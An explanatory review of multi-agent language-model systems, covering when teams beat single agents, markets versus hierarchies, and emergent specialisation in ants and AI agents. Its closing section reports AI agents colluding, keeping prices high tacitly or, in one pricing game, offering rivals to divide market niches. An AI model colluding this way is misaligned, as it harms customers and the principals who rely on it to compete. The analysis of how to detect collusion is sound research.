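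Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in some runs. On BrowseComp-Plus, a weaker Claude model leading stronger workers scored 42%, while a stronger one leading weaker workers scored 37%. Weaker leaders with stronger workers also did better in the OpenAI and Google pairs, by two and five points. Cursor had good results with what looks like the opposite arrangement, a strong planner and cheap workers, possibly because most of the relevant knowledge in web research comes from what the workers read, while in Cursor's project it came from the plan.

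### How far to trust the 45% threshold

The best-known result of the study is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. A strong agent leaves few failures for a team to fix, but the coordination cost remains. The number comes from an equation that Kim and colleagues fitted to all 260 results. In it, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236z

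where z is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero when z is 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%.

The position of that threshold is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and that range alone could put the threshold anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. The −0.236 estimate is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105) when the analysis accounts for similarities among results on the same benchmark. A low single-agent score also doesn't guarantee that a team will help. Single agents averaged less than 45% on three benchmarks, and adding a lead and workers raised the score by 81% on one, left it unchanged on another and lowered it by 19% on the third.

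Chance can also create the appearance of a threshold. Suppose a single agent and a team would both solve half of all tasks in the long run. If the single agent happens to solve 8 of 20, the team seems to raise the score by 10 percentage points, and if it happens to solve 12, the team seems to lower the score by 10. Teams then appear to help weak agents and harm strong ones, although they do neither. Two of the six benchmarks had only 20 tasks per configuration.

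Kim and colleagues' full equation explains about 37% of the variation in results held out from fitting (R² = 0.373). A simpler equation with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so detailed measurements of coordination add very little. The full equation correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations on the same benchmarks. For three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, however, it always predicted that the mixture would do best, which was wrong each time.

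In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the threshold on customer service. A language model played the customer of an airline, a shop or a telephone company. Either one agent handled the conversation, or a lead agent talked to the customer while a second agent operated the company's database and a third advised on its policies. The team could write up to four times the number of tokens that was enough for a single agent in three-quarters of conversations.

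The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and company and about equally well in the other. Across the 12 combinations in the main analysis, it trailed by an average of 28 percentage points. It also trailed by 13 and 22 points in the two combinations where the single agent scored clearly below 45%, which is where the team should have helped. Without a limit on tokens, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

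This team had an unusual handicap, because only the database agent had the definitions of the database tools and the lead had to give orders without them. Of the lead's orders to change a record, 13% named a tool that didn't exist, and only 25% went through exactly as written. In a small trial where the lead could see the definitions, 13 of 18 went through exactly as written. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against hierarchies in general, but it shows how much a team can lose when the planning agent lacks knowledge that the acting agent has.

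Teams also did worse than a single model in earlier studies, but by a smaller margin. *PACE* pooled 358 comparisons between a team and a single attempt by one model, and the teams averaged 3.2 points lower. About half of these comparisons come from one study, and the gap shrinks to 1.0 point if every study counts equally. It is fairer to compare teams with one model that answers several times and takes a vote, since that also uses extra tokens. In 360 comparisons with methods that draw several answers from one model, the teams averaged 5.1 points lower and scored higher in only 24% of them.

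### Why a checking hub helps

A hierarchy can check every result at a hub, unlike agents that work separately, and this reduces failures even if the hub misses some errors. Suppose a job has ten subtasks, each fails 5% of the time, and one failure spoils the whole job. If the failures are independent, the job fails with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the hub catches three errors in four and has them fixed, each subtask fails only 1.25% of the time, and the job fails with probability 1 − 0.9875¹⁰, or about 12%.

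Whether checking is worth it depends on the price of a check. If each subtask costs $1 and a failed job has to start again, a successful job costs an average of $16.70 without checks. With checks at 20 cents each, the average is about $14. Checking saves money only if a check costs less than about 44 cents. That limit would be lower if the hub sometimes rejected correct work.

Kim and colleagues' measure of "error amplification" fits this account. With a single agent set at 1, it was 17.2 for separate agents, 7.8 for peers in discussion, 5.1 for the mixture and 4.4 for a lead with workers. The measure is an estimate, based on the records of the runs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not a count of wrong answers. Separate agents failed 63.0% of tasks, only about 1.2 times the single agent's 53.4%. They were also easy to beat, because the program that joined their answers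 didn't compare the answers or take a vote.

Agents under a lead failed 53.7% of tasks, almost the same share as a single agent. The lead did catch errors. With a lead, agents lost track of facts they had already established at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. On average, though, the overhead of coordination cancelled out the gains from checking.

### Telling agents how to organise themselves

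A hierarchy that exists only in the prompt may change very little. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a browser-based text fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum and a code repository. One version of the prompt told the agents to form teams, another specified which teams to form, and a third named one agent as CEO and told the rest to take assignments from it.

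The three prompts made little difference. All the games were bad, with incomprehensible controls and speeds unsuited to people. When every result is this poor, a better way of organising the work could go unnoticed.

How the agents worked together depended heavily on the model generation. Anthropic tracked how many proposed changes entered the shared program and how much agents worked on files that others had also written.

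| Model | Proposed changes that entered the program | Work on shared files |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | few, especially in large groups | little |
| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | most | very little |
| Sonnet 5 | most | much more |

In groups of 80, agents running on Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes and those on Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but the agents abandoned many of these changes because they conflicted. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by each keeping to their own files. Only agents on Sonnet 5 shared work and still abandoned few changes.

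*When Does Hierarchy Help?* (2026) found the opposite in a simulated factory with five areas and twelve work cells. Switching between four ways of coordinating the agents changed the results more than switching between GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5. The findings may differ because the factory study built each arrangement into the software that ran the agents, as Cursor did with many of its rules, while the game builders only received an instruction.

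Agents may not need much organisation when their work divides into almost independent parts. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, with a forum for sharing findings and another agent to judge them. Running on Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents that each searched an assigned part of the code, without communicating, found 21 using 6.5 million. But about half of the group's flaws lay outside the areas the separate agents searched. Within those areas, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so running both would find more than running either alone.

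### When to fold subagents into one loop

In October 2026, Anthropic advised companies to use fewer subagents, the helper agents that a main agent calls on. According to its *Building agents* (2026), many companies had built separate agents for sorting requests, planning and handling each subject, and would do better to combine them into one main loop. In Anthropic's comparisons across several companies, a single agent with "skills" (instructions it loads only when needed) often produced better work than a team of subagents, and was often cheaper and faster.

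One company had a dozen specialists behind a single customer service agent. The specialists made it hard to keep a consistent tone, and passing requests between them added delays. Companies often end up with such designs because each department builds its own agent, so the division of work follows the organisation chart. The chart is a poor guide to how the work separates, because a customer who wants to return one item and exchange another has one problem, even if two departments deal with it.

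Anthropic still recommends subagents in three situations:

- The main agent's work gets measurably worse because its context has grown too long.
- Several tasks can run in parallel, each with a fresh context that nobody needs afterwards.
- The main agent has trouble choosing among its tools, or its instructions conflict.

It also still uses them to check work and limit each agent's permissions. In all these cases, separating the context is useful in itself. The advice comes from experience with customers, not from a controlled experiment, but it agrees with Yang and Shi's results on the same kind of work.

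### Markets against hierarchies

Very few experiments compare a market directly with a hierarchy. *Why Coase needs Hayek* describes one. It is a post on Strange Loop Canon, the blog of Rohit Krishnan, one of the two researchers behind MarketBench. In one arrangement, the most capable model acted as a hub and sent questions to other models as it saw fit. In another, it answered every question itself, and in a third, all the models competed for each question. The hub cost four times as much as the market and did worse.

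That is evidence against using an expensive model to route questions, but a lead agent also divides the work and has the results checked. The central router in MarketBench's live test did about as well as the bidding, but it too only chose an agent for each task.

Other studies did not compare markets with a lead agent and its workers. Gemp and colleagues compared trained bidders with untrained single agents and an untrained router. Qi and colleagues compared a market with single agents, evolutionary methods and debate among peers. A fairer test would give a lead agent and its workers the same models, tools, token budget and practice tasks as the market.

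A system called an auction isn't necessarily a market either. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), each agent submits a plan as its bid, and all the agents score the plans as a jury. A formula then weighs each plan's estimated value against its cost. Fradkin and Krishnan don't count this as a market, because the agents' bids don't include a price that reflects their own chance of success.

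Bidding adds coordination overhead, which comparisons should include. Zhou and colleagues ask every eligible agent how confident it is about every part of a task, so 100 parts and 10 agents require 1,000 queries. If an agent has to read 5,000 tokens to judge a part, the bidding uses 5 million tokens before any work begins. A lead that already knew the workers' abilities could read each part once, using 500,000 tokens. An auction is therefore easier to justify when doing each part takes much more work than reading its description, or when choosing the wrong agent would have serious consequences.

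Some designs combine a hierarchy with a market, and others use neither. Gemp and colleagues describe a system by Liu and colleagues in which agents bid for a task and the winner can auction off parts of it to subcontractors, much as in Smith's contract net. A central model estimates what the work is worth, and the bidders estimate only their own costs. Agents are bad at estimating success, and this design leaves that estimate to the central model, which receives every bid.

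*Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) replaces the lead agent with a list of tasks and a shared record of findings, much like the database in the November Fermat run. This is meant to reduce the time agents lose by waiting for each other or repeating each other's work. Agents working separately rediscover what others already know, agents discussing as peers wait for each round to end, and a lead agent waits for its workers to report. With a shared record, no agent has to wait for a round or a report.

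## Emergent specialisation: what it is and how it arises

Agents that take tasks from a shared list may settle into different kinds of work without anyone telling them to. In a programming team, for example, one agent might keep picking up database bugs while another writes most of the tests. This is emergent specialisation if the division arose from interaction, learning or selection rather than assignment, and if each agent does its narrow range of tasks better or with fewer resources than the others in its population.

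### Patterns that only look like specialisation

Biologists study the same question in ant colonies, where no ant hands out the work. Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2021), in *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor*, define division of labour as non-random differences in what individuals do that stay consistent over time. *Mutualism and division of labour* treats division of labour as a matter of degree and notes that it doesn't automatically benefit the group. A colony or team can have a division of labour without having specialists, because specialists must also be good at their part.

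A designer can create a division of labour by writing roles into the prompts. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) compared teams with and without such roles on olympiad mathematics. With roles, all the agents in a team gave their own final answers in at most 12% of first rounds, compared with at least 85% without roles. The gap arose partly because the prompt without roles also asked each agent for its best answer. The roles kept the agents doing different things but did not improve the team's first answer. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) found that giving a model a professional title did not improve its predictions from data, and that a role helped only when it came with a procedure to follow.

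Agents can also differ in style without differing in skill. El Kandoussi (2026), in *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, put seven different models in a group chat, told each only its nickname and who else was there, and gave them a project to plan, such as a food delivery app. Two other models then labelled every message, for example as taking the lead or agreeing with someone. On a scale where 1 means an identical mix of behaviour, the agents' average similarity was 0.56, compared with 0.85 in a group of eight copies of one model. But El Kandoussi did not measure how good the plans were, so the agents may have differed only in style. The same caveat applies to *OpenLife* (2026), in which six agents on a chat server became easier to tell apart over time.

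Agents may also divide the work only to keep out of each other's way. In Anthropic's game-building test, some agents kept to their own files for this reason. An agent that always edits the combat file may be no better at writing combat code than the agent that always edits the map. Rival sellers sometimes divide a market for a worse reason, to avoid competing.

One agent may even be idle. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) trained two agents to play Overcooked, a cooking game. About 69% of one agent's choices were to load onions, while the other waited about 72% of the time. They never handed anything to each other. The pair had clearly different jobs and a high score, but one agent did nearly all the work.

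### Three tests

One test of specialisation is whether the division of labour persists. Ulrich and colleagues rank the ants in a colony by how much they do a task on one day and again on the next, then correlate the two rankings. The correlation is close to 1 if the same ants keep doing the task and close to 0 if ants take it up at random each day. For language-model agents, *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) reports a "lock-in" score, which measures how settled the division is. The score was 0.972 when the agents had equal skills, and it rose faster and reached 0.985 when their skills complemented each other.

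Some divisions of labour are useful but do not persist. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, let agents choose their own roles. The agents worked in a fixed order, and each one read the finished work of those before it, then picked a role or sat the task out. Eight agents produced 5,006 different roles because they invented new ones for each task, so none became a lasting specialist. In groups of 16 running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, this arrangement scored 0.875 out of 1, compared with 0.767 when a coordinator assigned the roles. The coordinator's workers ran at the same time and couldn't read each other's results, so the gain may have come from reading earlier work rather than from the freedom to choose.

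Another test is whether dividing the work improves results. The fair comparison is with the same agents, on the same budget, each doing a mixture of tasks. A team that divides its work may beat a single agent only because it used more tokens.

The remaining test for specialisation is to swap the agents' jobs. If output stays the same, the agents are interchangeable. For language models, the result depends on what the experimenter swaps, because agents often run on identical copies of one model and differ only in their prompts, notes and tools. Swapping the notes moves the specialism from one copy to the other, but swapping only the copies changes nothing.

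In other populations, the agents' model weights differ. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* also covers Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans the river. Each of the seven agents had its own adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the shared model. Without any labels, three became harvesters that collected 57 to 60 apples each, three cleaned the river and collected none, and one hardly moved. When all seven shared one adapter, they behaved almost identically.

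Swapping agents' tasks can show that the agents differ, but not why. An agent whose only tool is a search engine will fail at another agent's calculations no matter how long the two have worked together. Telling whether a specialism emerged also requires knowing how the agents started.

### Comparative advantage

Agents that differ from the start can gain by dividing the work, even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose every item needs drafting and then checking. In an hour, a fast agent can draft 6 items or check 3, and a slow agent can draft 2 or check 2. Working alone, the fast agent spends 10 minutes drafting each item and 20 minutes checking it, so it finishes 2 items an hour. The slow agent needs 30 minutes for each step, so it finishes 1. Their combined output when each works alone is therefore 3 items an hour.

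Now let the slow agent only check. It checks 2 items an hour, and the fast agent drafts everything and checks the rest. If x is the number of finished items, the fast agent's hour divides into

x/6 + (x − 2)/3 = 1

which gives x = 3.33. The fast agent spends about 33 minutes drafting and 27 minutes checking, and output rises by 11%.

The gain arises because the fast agent gives up two drafts for every item it checks, while the slow agent gives up only one. The slow agent therefore has a comparative advantage in checking, even though it checks more slowly. If the slow agent only drafted instead, output would fall to 2.67 items. Complete specialisation would lower output further, because the slow agent could check only 2 of the fast agent's 6 drafts.

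Prices can produce this division without anyone calculating it. Suppose a finished item sells for $3, with $1 going to the draft and $2 to the check. The slow agent makes $2 an hour by drafting and $4 by checking, so it checks. The fast agent makes $6 an hour either way and is willing to do both. If drafts paid $1.20 and checks $1.80, the fast agent would prefer to only draft and the slow agent to only check. Unchecked drafts would pile up, and the price of a draft would fall. At the balanced prices, the slow agent earns $1 an hour more than it would working alone, while the fast agent earns the same as before.

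Handovers can also wipe out the gain. Two items change hands every hour, and if the fast agent has to spend five minutes writing a handover note for each, output falls back to 3. There is no gain either if both agents give up the same number of drafts to make a check. Identical copies of a model with identical contexts are in this position, so they need some other way to become different.

### Reinforcement of small differences

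Small differences can grow if doing a task makes an agent more likely to do it again. Research on insects has a mathematical model of how individuals take up tasks, based on response thresholds. Every task has a stimulus s, which measures how badly the colony needs it, such as the hunger of the larvae. Every ant has a threshold θ for that task. An idle ant that encounters the stimulus starts work with probability

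P = s^η/(s^η + θ^η)

where η sets how sharply the ant responds. With η at 2 and a stimulus of 10, an ant with a threshold of 5 starts work 80% of the time, and an ant with a threshold of 20 does so 20% of the time. The work then reduces the stimulus:

new s = old s + δ − α × (share of ants doing the task)

Here δ is how fast the need grows and α is how efficiently the ants work. Ants with low thresholds usually respond first and keep the need low, so the others rarely take part. If the responsive ants disappear, the need grows until others step in, without a manager having to assign them.

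Ulrich and colleagues simulated colonies in which thresholds differed but all the ants worked equally well. Colonies that mixed two types of ant, one with a lower average threshold than the other, had a stronger division of labour than colonies of a single type. But their members spent the same average time on each task. The division persisted without improving anything, because a low threshold makes an ant more willing to do a task without making it any better at the task.

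In that version, the differences exist from the start. Theraulaz, Bonabeau and Deneubourg, in *Response threshold reinforcement and division of labour in insect societies* (1998), showed how they can arise among identical individuals. An ant's threshold for a task falls when it does the task and rises when it doesn't. Suppose two ants both start with a threshold of 10, the stimulus is 10, and each step changes a threshold by 2. Each ant starts with a 50% chance of responding. If only one does the task, its chance of responding next time rises to 61% and the other's falls to 41%. If the same ant does the task for four steps in a row, the chances become 96% and 24%. The rule makes it likely that one ant will become the specialist, but chance determines which one.

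If practice also improves skill, the division of labour starts to raise productivity. *Ants in a Labyrinth* gives this as the usual reason why specialisation does so, but notes an exception in ants.

Experiments with ants support only part of the theory. *Division of labour in colony defence in a clonal ant* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly identical workers still divided the job of defending the colony, and that the division was stronger in larger colonies. Ulrich and colleagues tracked 120 colonies of the same species. When they mixed two genetic types, the types behaved more alike than when kept separately. When they mixed large and small ants, the two groups became more different, and mixing ages had no clear effect. Differences in thresholds could not explain all of these results. The model matched them only when ants could also differ in efficiency and larvae could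 differ in how much care they demanded.

An agent's context can make it specialise, even though a language model has no thresholds. An agent that has just fixed a database bug already has the relevant files in its context window, so it needs fewer tokens to fix the next one than another agent would. The advantage disappears when the agent starts again with an empty window, unless it has kept notes. *Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model* cites a comparable result for insects, in which the location of tasks can make individuals specialise briefly even without thresholds.

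Agents that continue to learn can diverge permanently. In *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026), four identical agents competed in four kinds of financial market. Each agent had a weight for every kind of market, and all the weights started at 0.25. An agent that won a few early rounds in one kind of market became better at it and then won more. The table shows how the weight on each agent's eventual speciality grew.

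| Eventual speciality | Start | Round 50 | Round 200 | Round 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising market | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Falling market | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Sideways market | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Volatile market | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.77 |

Larger populations may take longer to specialise. *Emergent Specialization in Populations of Self-Supervised Collaborative Vision Experts* (2026) trained image-recognition models that each learned separately which of the others to ask for help. Groups of eight specialised later than groups of four, because each model had fewer chances to practise choosing a helper. Models with more parameters specialised earlier. In the group of four, all the other models agreed on the expert for 98.3% of images, compared with 88% in the group of eight.

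### A scoring rule that rewards specialising

The system that assigns tasks can also reinforce specialisation. If it gives each task to the agents with the best records on similar tasks, agents that succeed early get more practice and build better records. Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, built such a system on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. They are a different group from the one behind Economy of Minds.

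Their simulation had 20 agents, ten skills and 50 rounds of five tasks. An agent had a weight between 0 and 1 for each skill, and its score for a task was

score = λ₁ × (average weight on the required skills) + λ₂ × reputation − λ₃ × workload

where the λs set how much each part counts. Agents with higher scores were more likely to get the task. After the task, the software updated the weight on each skill that the task had required:

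new weight = μ × old weight + (1 − μ) × performance

With μ at 0.9, a perfect performance raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.55. The higher weight improves the agent's chance of getting the next task of that kind, so the rule itself pushes agents towards specialising.

Qi, Zhu and colleagues report that specialists emerged. By the last round, spatial reasoning was the top skill of four agents, and breaking tasks into steps was the top skill of three. But every agent has a top skill, and if 20 agents were each assigned one of ten at random, at least four would usually share the same one. The agents had also started with different skills.

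A better measure is entropy, which is low when an agent's weights are concentrated on a few skills. Average entropy was 2.31 bits at the beginning and 2.315 bits at the end, about what an agent with five equally strong skills would have. No agent fell below 1.4 bits, the study's threshold for a specialist. The paper concludes that the agents "retained generalist profiles" and suggests that feedback may have been too similar across skills.

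The share of successful tasks rose from 80% to 94%, but a formula decided whether each task succeeded. It used the match between the required skills and the agent's declared ones, minus a penalty for workload. The gain therefore shows that matching improved within the simulation, not that any agent learned to do its work better, and it is little evidence of what language models can do.

### How Economy of Minds selects its agents

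Specialists can also arise when a population produces many variants and keeps the successful ones. Qi and colleagues built Economy of Minds on this principle, using the bucket brigade to decide which agents succeed. All the agents run on the same unchanging model. Each agent consists of a fixed bid, a sum of virtual money and two prompts, one describing when it should act (its wake-up condition) and the other what it should do.

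At each step, the model checks each agent's wake-up condition against the current state of the task to determine which agents are eligible. The eligible agent with the highest bid acts and pays that bid to the agent that acted before it, as in Holland's system.

Every agent pays rent from time to time, so an agent that never does anything useful slowly runs out of money. Bankrupt agents leave the population. The software then restores the surviving agents' money and repeats the task.

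A language model creates new agents by copying the richest agent with slight changes, or by rewriting the prompts of a failed or poor agent to correct its mistakes. Qi and colleagues call the copying exploitation and the rewriting exploration.

A newcomer has no record on which to base a bid, so the first time it is eligible, the software sets its bid slightly above the highest competing bid and never changes it. This guarantees the newcomer one win, which shows how well it performs. Qi and colleagues also tried letting the model choose bids, giving all agents the same bid, and making bids proportional to wealth, but the fixed rule worked best.

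Each agent's bid is fixed, but the population's bids move towards the value of a turn as agents enter and leave. Suppose the best agent for a certain step can earn $8 from it, including any reward and the next agent's payment, and the current winner bids $5. An equally good newcomer bids $5.10, a premium of 10 cents, and makes $2.90 each time it wins. It gets rich, and its altered copies enter with slightly higher bids, until the bids are close to $8. An agent that bids $8.50 loses 50 cents per win and eventually goes bankrupt. Qi and colleagues prove that the highest surviving bid ends up within one premium of the true value if the value stays constant and good newcomers keep arriving.

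The same pressure can make agents narrower. Suppose an agent bids $2 in each of the ten situations it wakes up for, but earns $5 in each of three and nothing in the rest. It pays $20 and receives $15, so it loses $5. A copy that wakes up only for the three good situations pays $6 and receives $15, so it makes $9. Selection favours the copy because it leaves the other seven situations to other agents.

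When training ends, the software freezes the population. It still uses the bids to choose who acts, but no money changes hands and no agents enter or leave.

### Results on five tasks

Qi and colleagues tested the system on competition mathematics, financial research, scientific research, the design of a chip for running neural networks, and the cost of sending data between cloud regions. For each task, the table shows the average result and the best run, and compares both with the strongest alternative.

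| Task | Strongest alternative | Economy, mean | Economy, best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, % correct | 51.9 (single agent) | 43.9 | 57.0 |
| Financial research, % correct | 50.0 (debate, or agents that share experience) | 52.5 | 65.0 |
| Scientific research, % correct | 1.8 mean, 5.0 best (agents that share experience) | 8.5 | 20.0 |
| Chip design, energy × time, lower is better | 43.1 (single agent) | 39.3 | – |
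| Data transfer, cost in dollars, lower is better | 930 (evolutionary coding agent) | 673 | 657 |

In the best run on mathematics, a population of Llama 3.1 8B agents rose from 15.9% to 57.0%, above the published score for a single agent on the same model. The average run was eight points below that published score. With Gemma 2 9B, another small model, the population reached 45.1%, against 44.3% for a single agent, but the paper doesn't give separate figures for the average and best runs.

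The financial and scientific tests had only 20 questions each, so one question is worth five percentage points. The economy's average lead was half a question in finance and less than a question and a half in science. For finance, Qi and colleagues highlight a score of 60%, which is between the mean and the best run.

The clearest success was in data transfer, where three attempts reduced the cost from about $1,035 for the starting program to an average of $673. The best of many attempts by a group without selection only reduced it to $999. The evolutionary coding agent ran for 300 rounds and the economy for 30, but a single round of the economy could include more than 20 actions. In chip design, the economy beat a single agent by an average of 9% across 24 parts of one neural network.

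None of these comparisons holds the amount of computing constant. The researchers still plan to compare the economy with a stronger model and with a single agent that gets more computation, all on equal budgets, according to *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), an article from their institute.

### Which parts of the economy mattered

For financial research, Qi and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time.

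| Version | Mean, % | Best run, % |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 52.5 | 65.0 |
| No auction | 48.0 | 58.5 |
| No altered copies of rich agents | 33.5 | 60.0 |
| No rewritten versions of failed agents | 26.0 | 40.0 |

Removing the auction lowered the mean score by less than one question. Removing either source of new agents lowered it much more, and without rewritten agents the population ended up well below the 45% it had scored before training. This suggests that variation and replacement contributed more to performance than prices did. The system still used money to choose which agents to copy and which to rewrite, so the experiment doesn't show that it could do without money.

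On mathematics, changing the amounts of money lowered the mean score by only two to five points. The mean was between 39.0% and 41.8% whether the rent was multiplied by ten, the reward was cut to a fifth or the reward was quadrupled. The best runs fell further, by at least ten points, from 57.0% to between 44.0% and 47.0%, but a best run depends much more on luck. The final score was also higher when the practice problems went from easy to hard (about 57%) than when they went from hard to easy (about 47%).

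Qi and colleagues also tested whether a generalist would take over. In financial research, each ordinary agent could use only one tool, such as a search of company filings or a web search. They added an agent that ran on the same model but had all four tools. The number of generalists rose briefly around the eleventh and twelfth tasks, then fell back to one. The filing specialists and web specialists each grew to between five and eight agents.

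Changes in the prompts suggest why. The filing agent's prompt gained specific checks for its own common mistakes, such as using figures from the wrong financial year, while the generalist's gained broad advice about breaking down questions, comparing sources and checking totals. Even if an agent has every tool, it still has to win each turn against an agent that has adapted to that kind of turn.

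However, the number of copies doesn't measure how much each agent contributed, and the specialists were already there when the generalist arrived. Starting with only generalists and observing whether specialists replaced them would be a stronger test.

### How much of it was emergent

The researchers designed the initial division of labour in all five populations. The mathematics agents were planners, executors and verifiers, each limited to short answers. The scientific population also had an agent for background literature, and the chip designers had historians to summarise earlier trials. The data-transfer population had six roles, from reading code to submitting it. In finance, the researchers divided the labour by restricting each agent to one tool. According to John's article, the roles were "largely defined through prompts".

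Selection changed how agents performed these roles, but it made them better at jobs they already had. In data transfer, an evaluator wasted early turns on resource-intensive tests of programs that had not improved. Its successors learned to start with checks that used few resources, and agents in other roles developed similar habits. In chip design, the population repeatedly found an effective way of arranging calculations in the chip's memory without being told about it.

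One family of agents took on a broader role over successive generations. In scientific research, descendants of a single executor handled nine of the eleven successful tasks. The original prompt had four simple instructions, but by the fifth generation it had eight, including several checks that had been the verifier's job, such as putting a result back into the original equations. Verifiers were then activated less often because they had less left to check. On one late task, a planner, an executor and an answering agent got full marks in three steps, while an earlier success had needed ten steps and every role.

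The sequence of roles arose only partly from the agents' own behaviour. The paths did not simply get shorter, since an early task had already followed the same three-step path and a late one again took ten steps. In the scientific task, a rule also stopped agents with the same role from acting twice in a row, which partly explains why an executor and a verifier alternated, and only an answering agent could act at the end.

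Economy of Minds is therefore good evidence that selection can refine an existing division of labour, but weak evidence that it can create one. Testing whether it can create one would require an experiment that starts with identical agents that all have every tool, lets selection run, and then swaps the prompts of any specialists that appear.

### Populations whose agents began alike

The 45 agents that Anthropic used to search for security flaws are closer to that experiment, because they started with identical prompts. Each had its own virtual machine, and they reviewed each other's findings. Anthropic reports that the agents built their own tools and "learned to specialize in particular types of vulnerability discovery". Unlike the agents in the blockchain simulation, they had no scoring rule directing them to specialise.

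A likely explanation is that an agent's context reinforces its focus. An agent that finds one kind of flaw has a method and perhaps a tool for finding more, and other agents can see on the forum that it is working on that kind. Copies of one model often make the same choice unless something separates them. But Anthropic describes only the outcome, with no figures for how long an agent stayed with one kind of flaw or what would have happened if the agents had exchanged their tools.

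It is also unclear whether specialising made the agents more productive, because separate agents needed about as many tokens per flaw in the areas that both searched. The number of flaws found also depended heavily on the model. The same kind of group found 266 with Mythos Preview but only 41 with the less capable Opus 4.8.

Training can also produce a division of labour among identical agents. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a lead agent, called the CEO, to hire up to eight specialists. All the agents share one set of weights, so they differ only in their roles, instructions and what they have read. Every agent learns from the result of the whole group, and the training does not try to work out how much each one contributed.

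The CEO assigns each specialist's role, so only the mixture of roles is emergent. It counts as emergent because nobody told the CEO whom to hire and its choices changed during training. On software projects, lead engineers rose from about 1% of hires to 11%. Across all tasks, reviewers and similar roles rose from 13% to 26%. On business simulations, the CEO hired more agents to manage risk.

The agents also changed how they divided software work. Early in training, 71% of opening plans gave different components to different agents, but by the end only 36% did. Plans in which one agent wrote the main program while others tested and reviewed it rose from 22% to 49%. Despite their title, the lead engineers mainly built software. They made twice as many tool calls for building as other specialists, and spent only 6.5% of their calls on coordination, compared with 31% for the rest. Similar changes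 appeared on tests outside the training tasks, so the model had learned a general habit.

Average scores on 16 tests rose from 46.3% to 51.8% during training, but the agents were also learning to do the work itself, so the new division of labour may explain only part of the gain. A single agent allowed to write as many tokens as the group recovered about four-fifths of the group's advantage. Working as a group did not help on the programming tests, although the division of labour had changed most clearly in software.

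## Collusion among agents

An unplanned division of work usually helps the agents' principals, but it can hurt other people if the agents ought to be competing. Suppose two shops' agents each settle on one product and leave the other to the rival. Each shop now has a specialist, but customers can no longer choose between the shops for either product and will probably pay more.

Collusion is cooperation among agents against the interests of their principals or of third parties. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that the term has no universal definition, and that the classic cases are secret and break a law or rule. Because it can be hard to say whether a simple trading program intends anything, most experiments judge agents by the prices they charge.

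### Agreement, tacit coordination and coincidence

Agents collude explicitly when they exchange messages and agree on what to charge. They collude tacitly when they send no messages, but each keeps its price high because it expects the others to retaliate against a cut. Agents can also charge the same price without reacting to one another. If ten shops use the same model to set prices and their supplier raises the price of coffee by $1, all ten agents may add $1.50, as each would have done if it had no competitors.

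Pricing programs can keep prices high simply because they are identical. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) had simple learning programs compete to sell identical goods. One program, UCB, favours prices that have earned well or that it has rarely tried. When two copies of UCB competed, the price stayed 93% of the way from cost to the highest allowed price, even though each copy learned only from its own profits. A likely reason is that the copies test the same prices at the same time, so neither finds out how much it could earn by undercutting the other.

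A high price is weak evidence of collusion, because pricing programs can drive prices up without colluding. Hammond and colleagues describe a case from 2011 in which two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until both were offering a biology textbook for $24 million.

A better check is to lower one agent's price and see how the others respond. An agent that ignores its rivals won't react, and one that competes may cut its own price to win customers back. A response indicates tacit coordination if it reduces the agent's profit now and makes sense only as a way to deter the next price cut.

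### Dividing labour or dividing a market

In August 2026, Anthropic described a pricing game in which one agent told the other sellers in the first round that it was "happy to coordinate who covers which niches". This would be a sensible way to divide the labour in a team building one online shop, but among rival shops it is an offer to divide the market. In 2025, the European Commission fined the delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo a total of €329 million, partly for allocating geographic markets between them. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists the difficulty of telling helpful cooperation from harmful collusion among the main unsolved problems.

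One test for collusion is whether anyone relies on the agents to decide independently and loses when they don't. Customers rely on rival shops to compete because that keeps prices down, but nobody relies on the members of a programming team to compete with each other.

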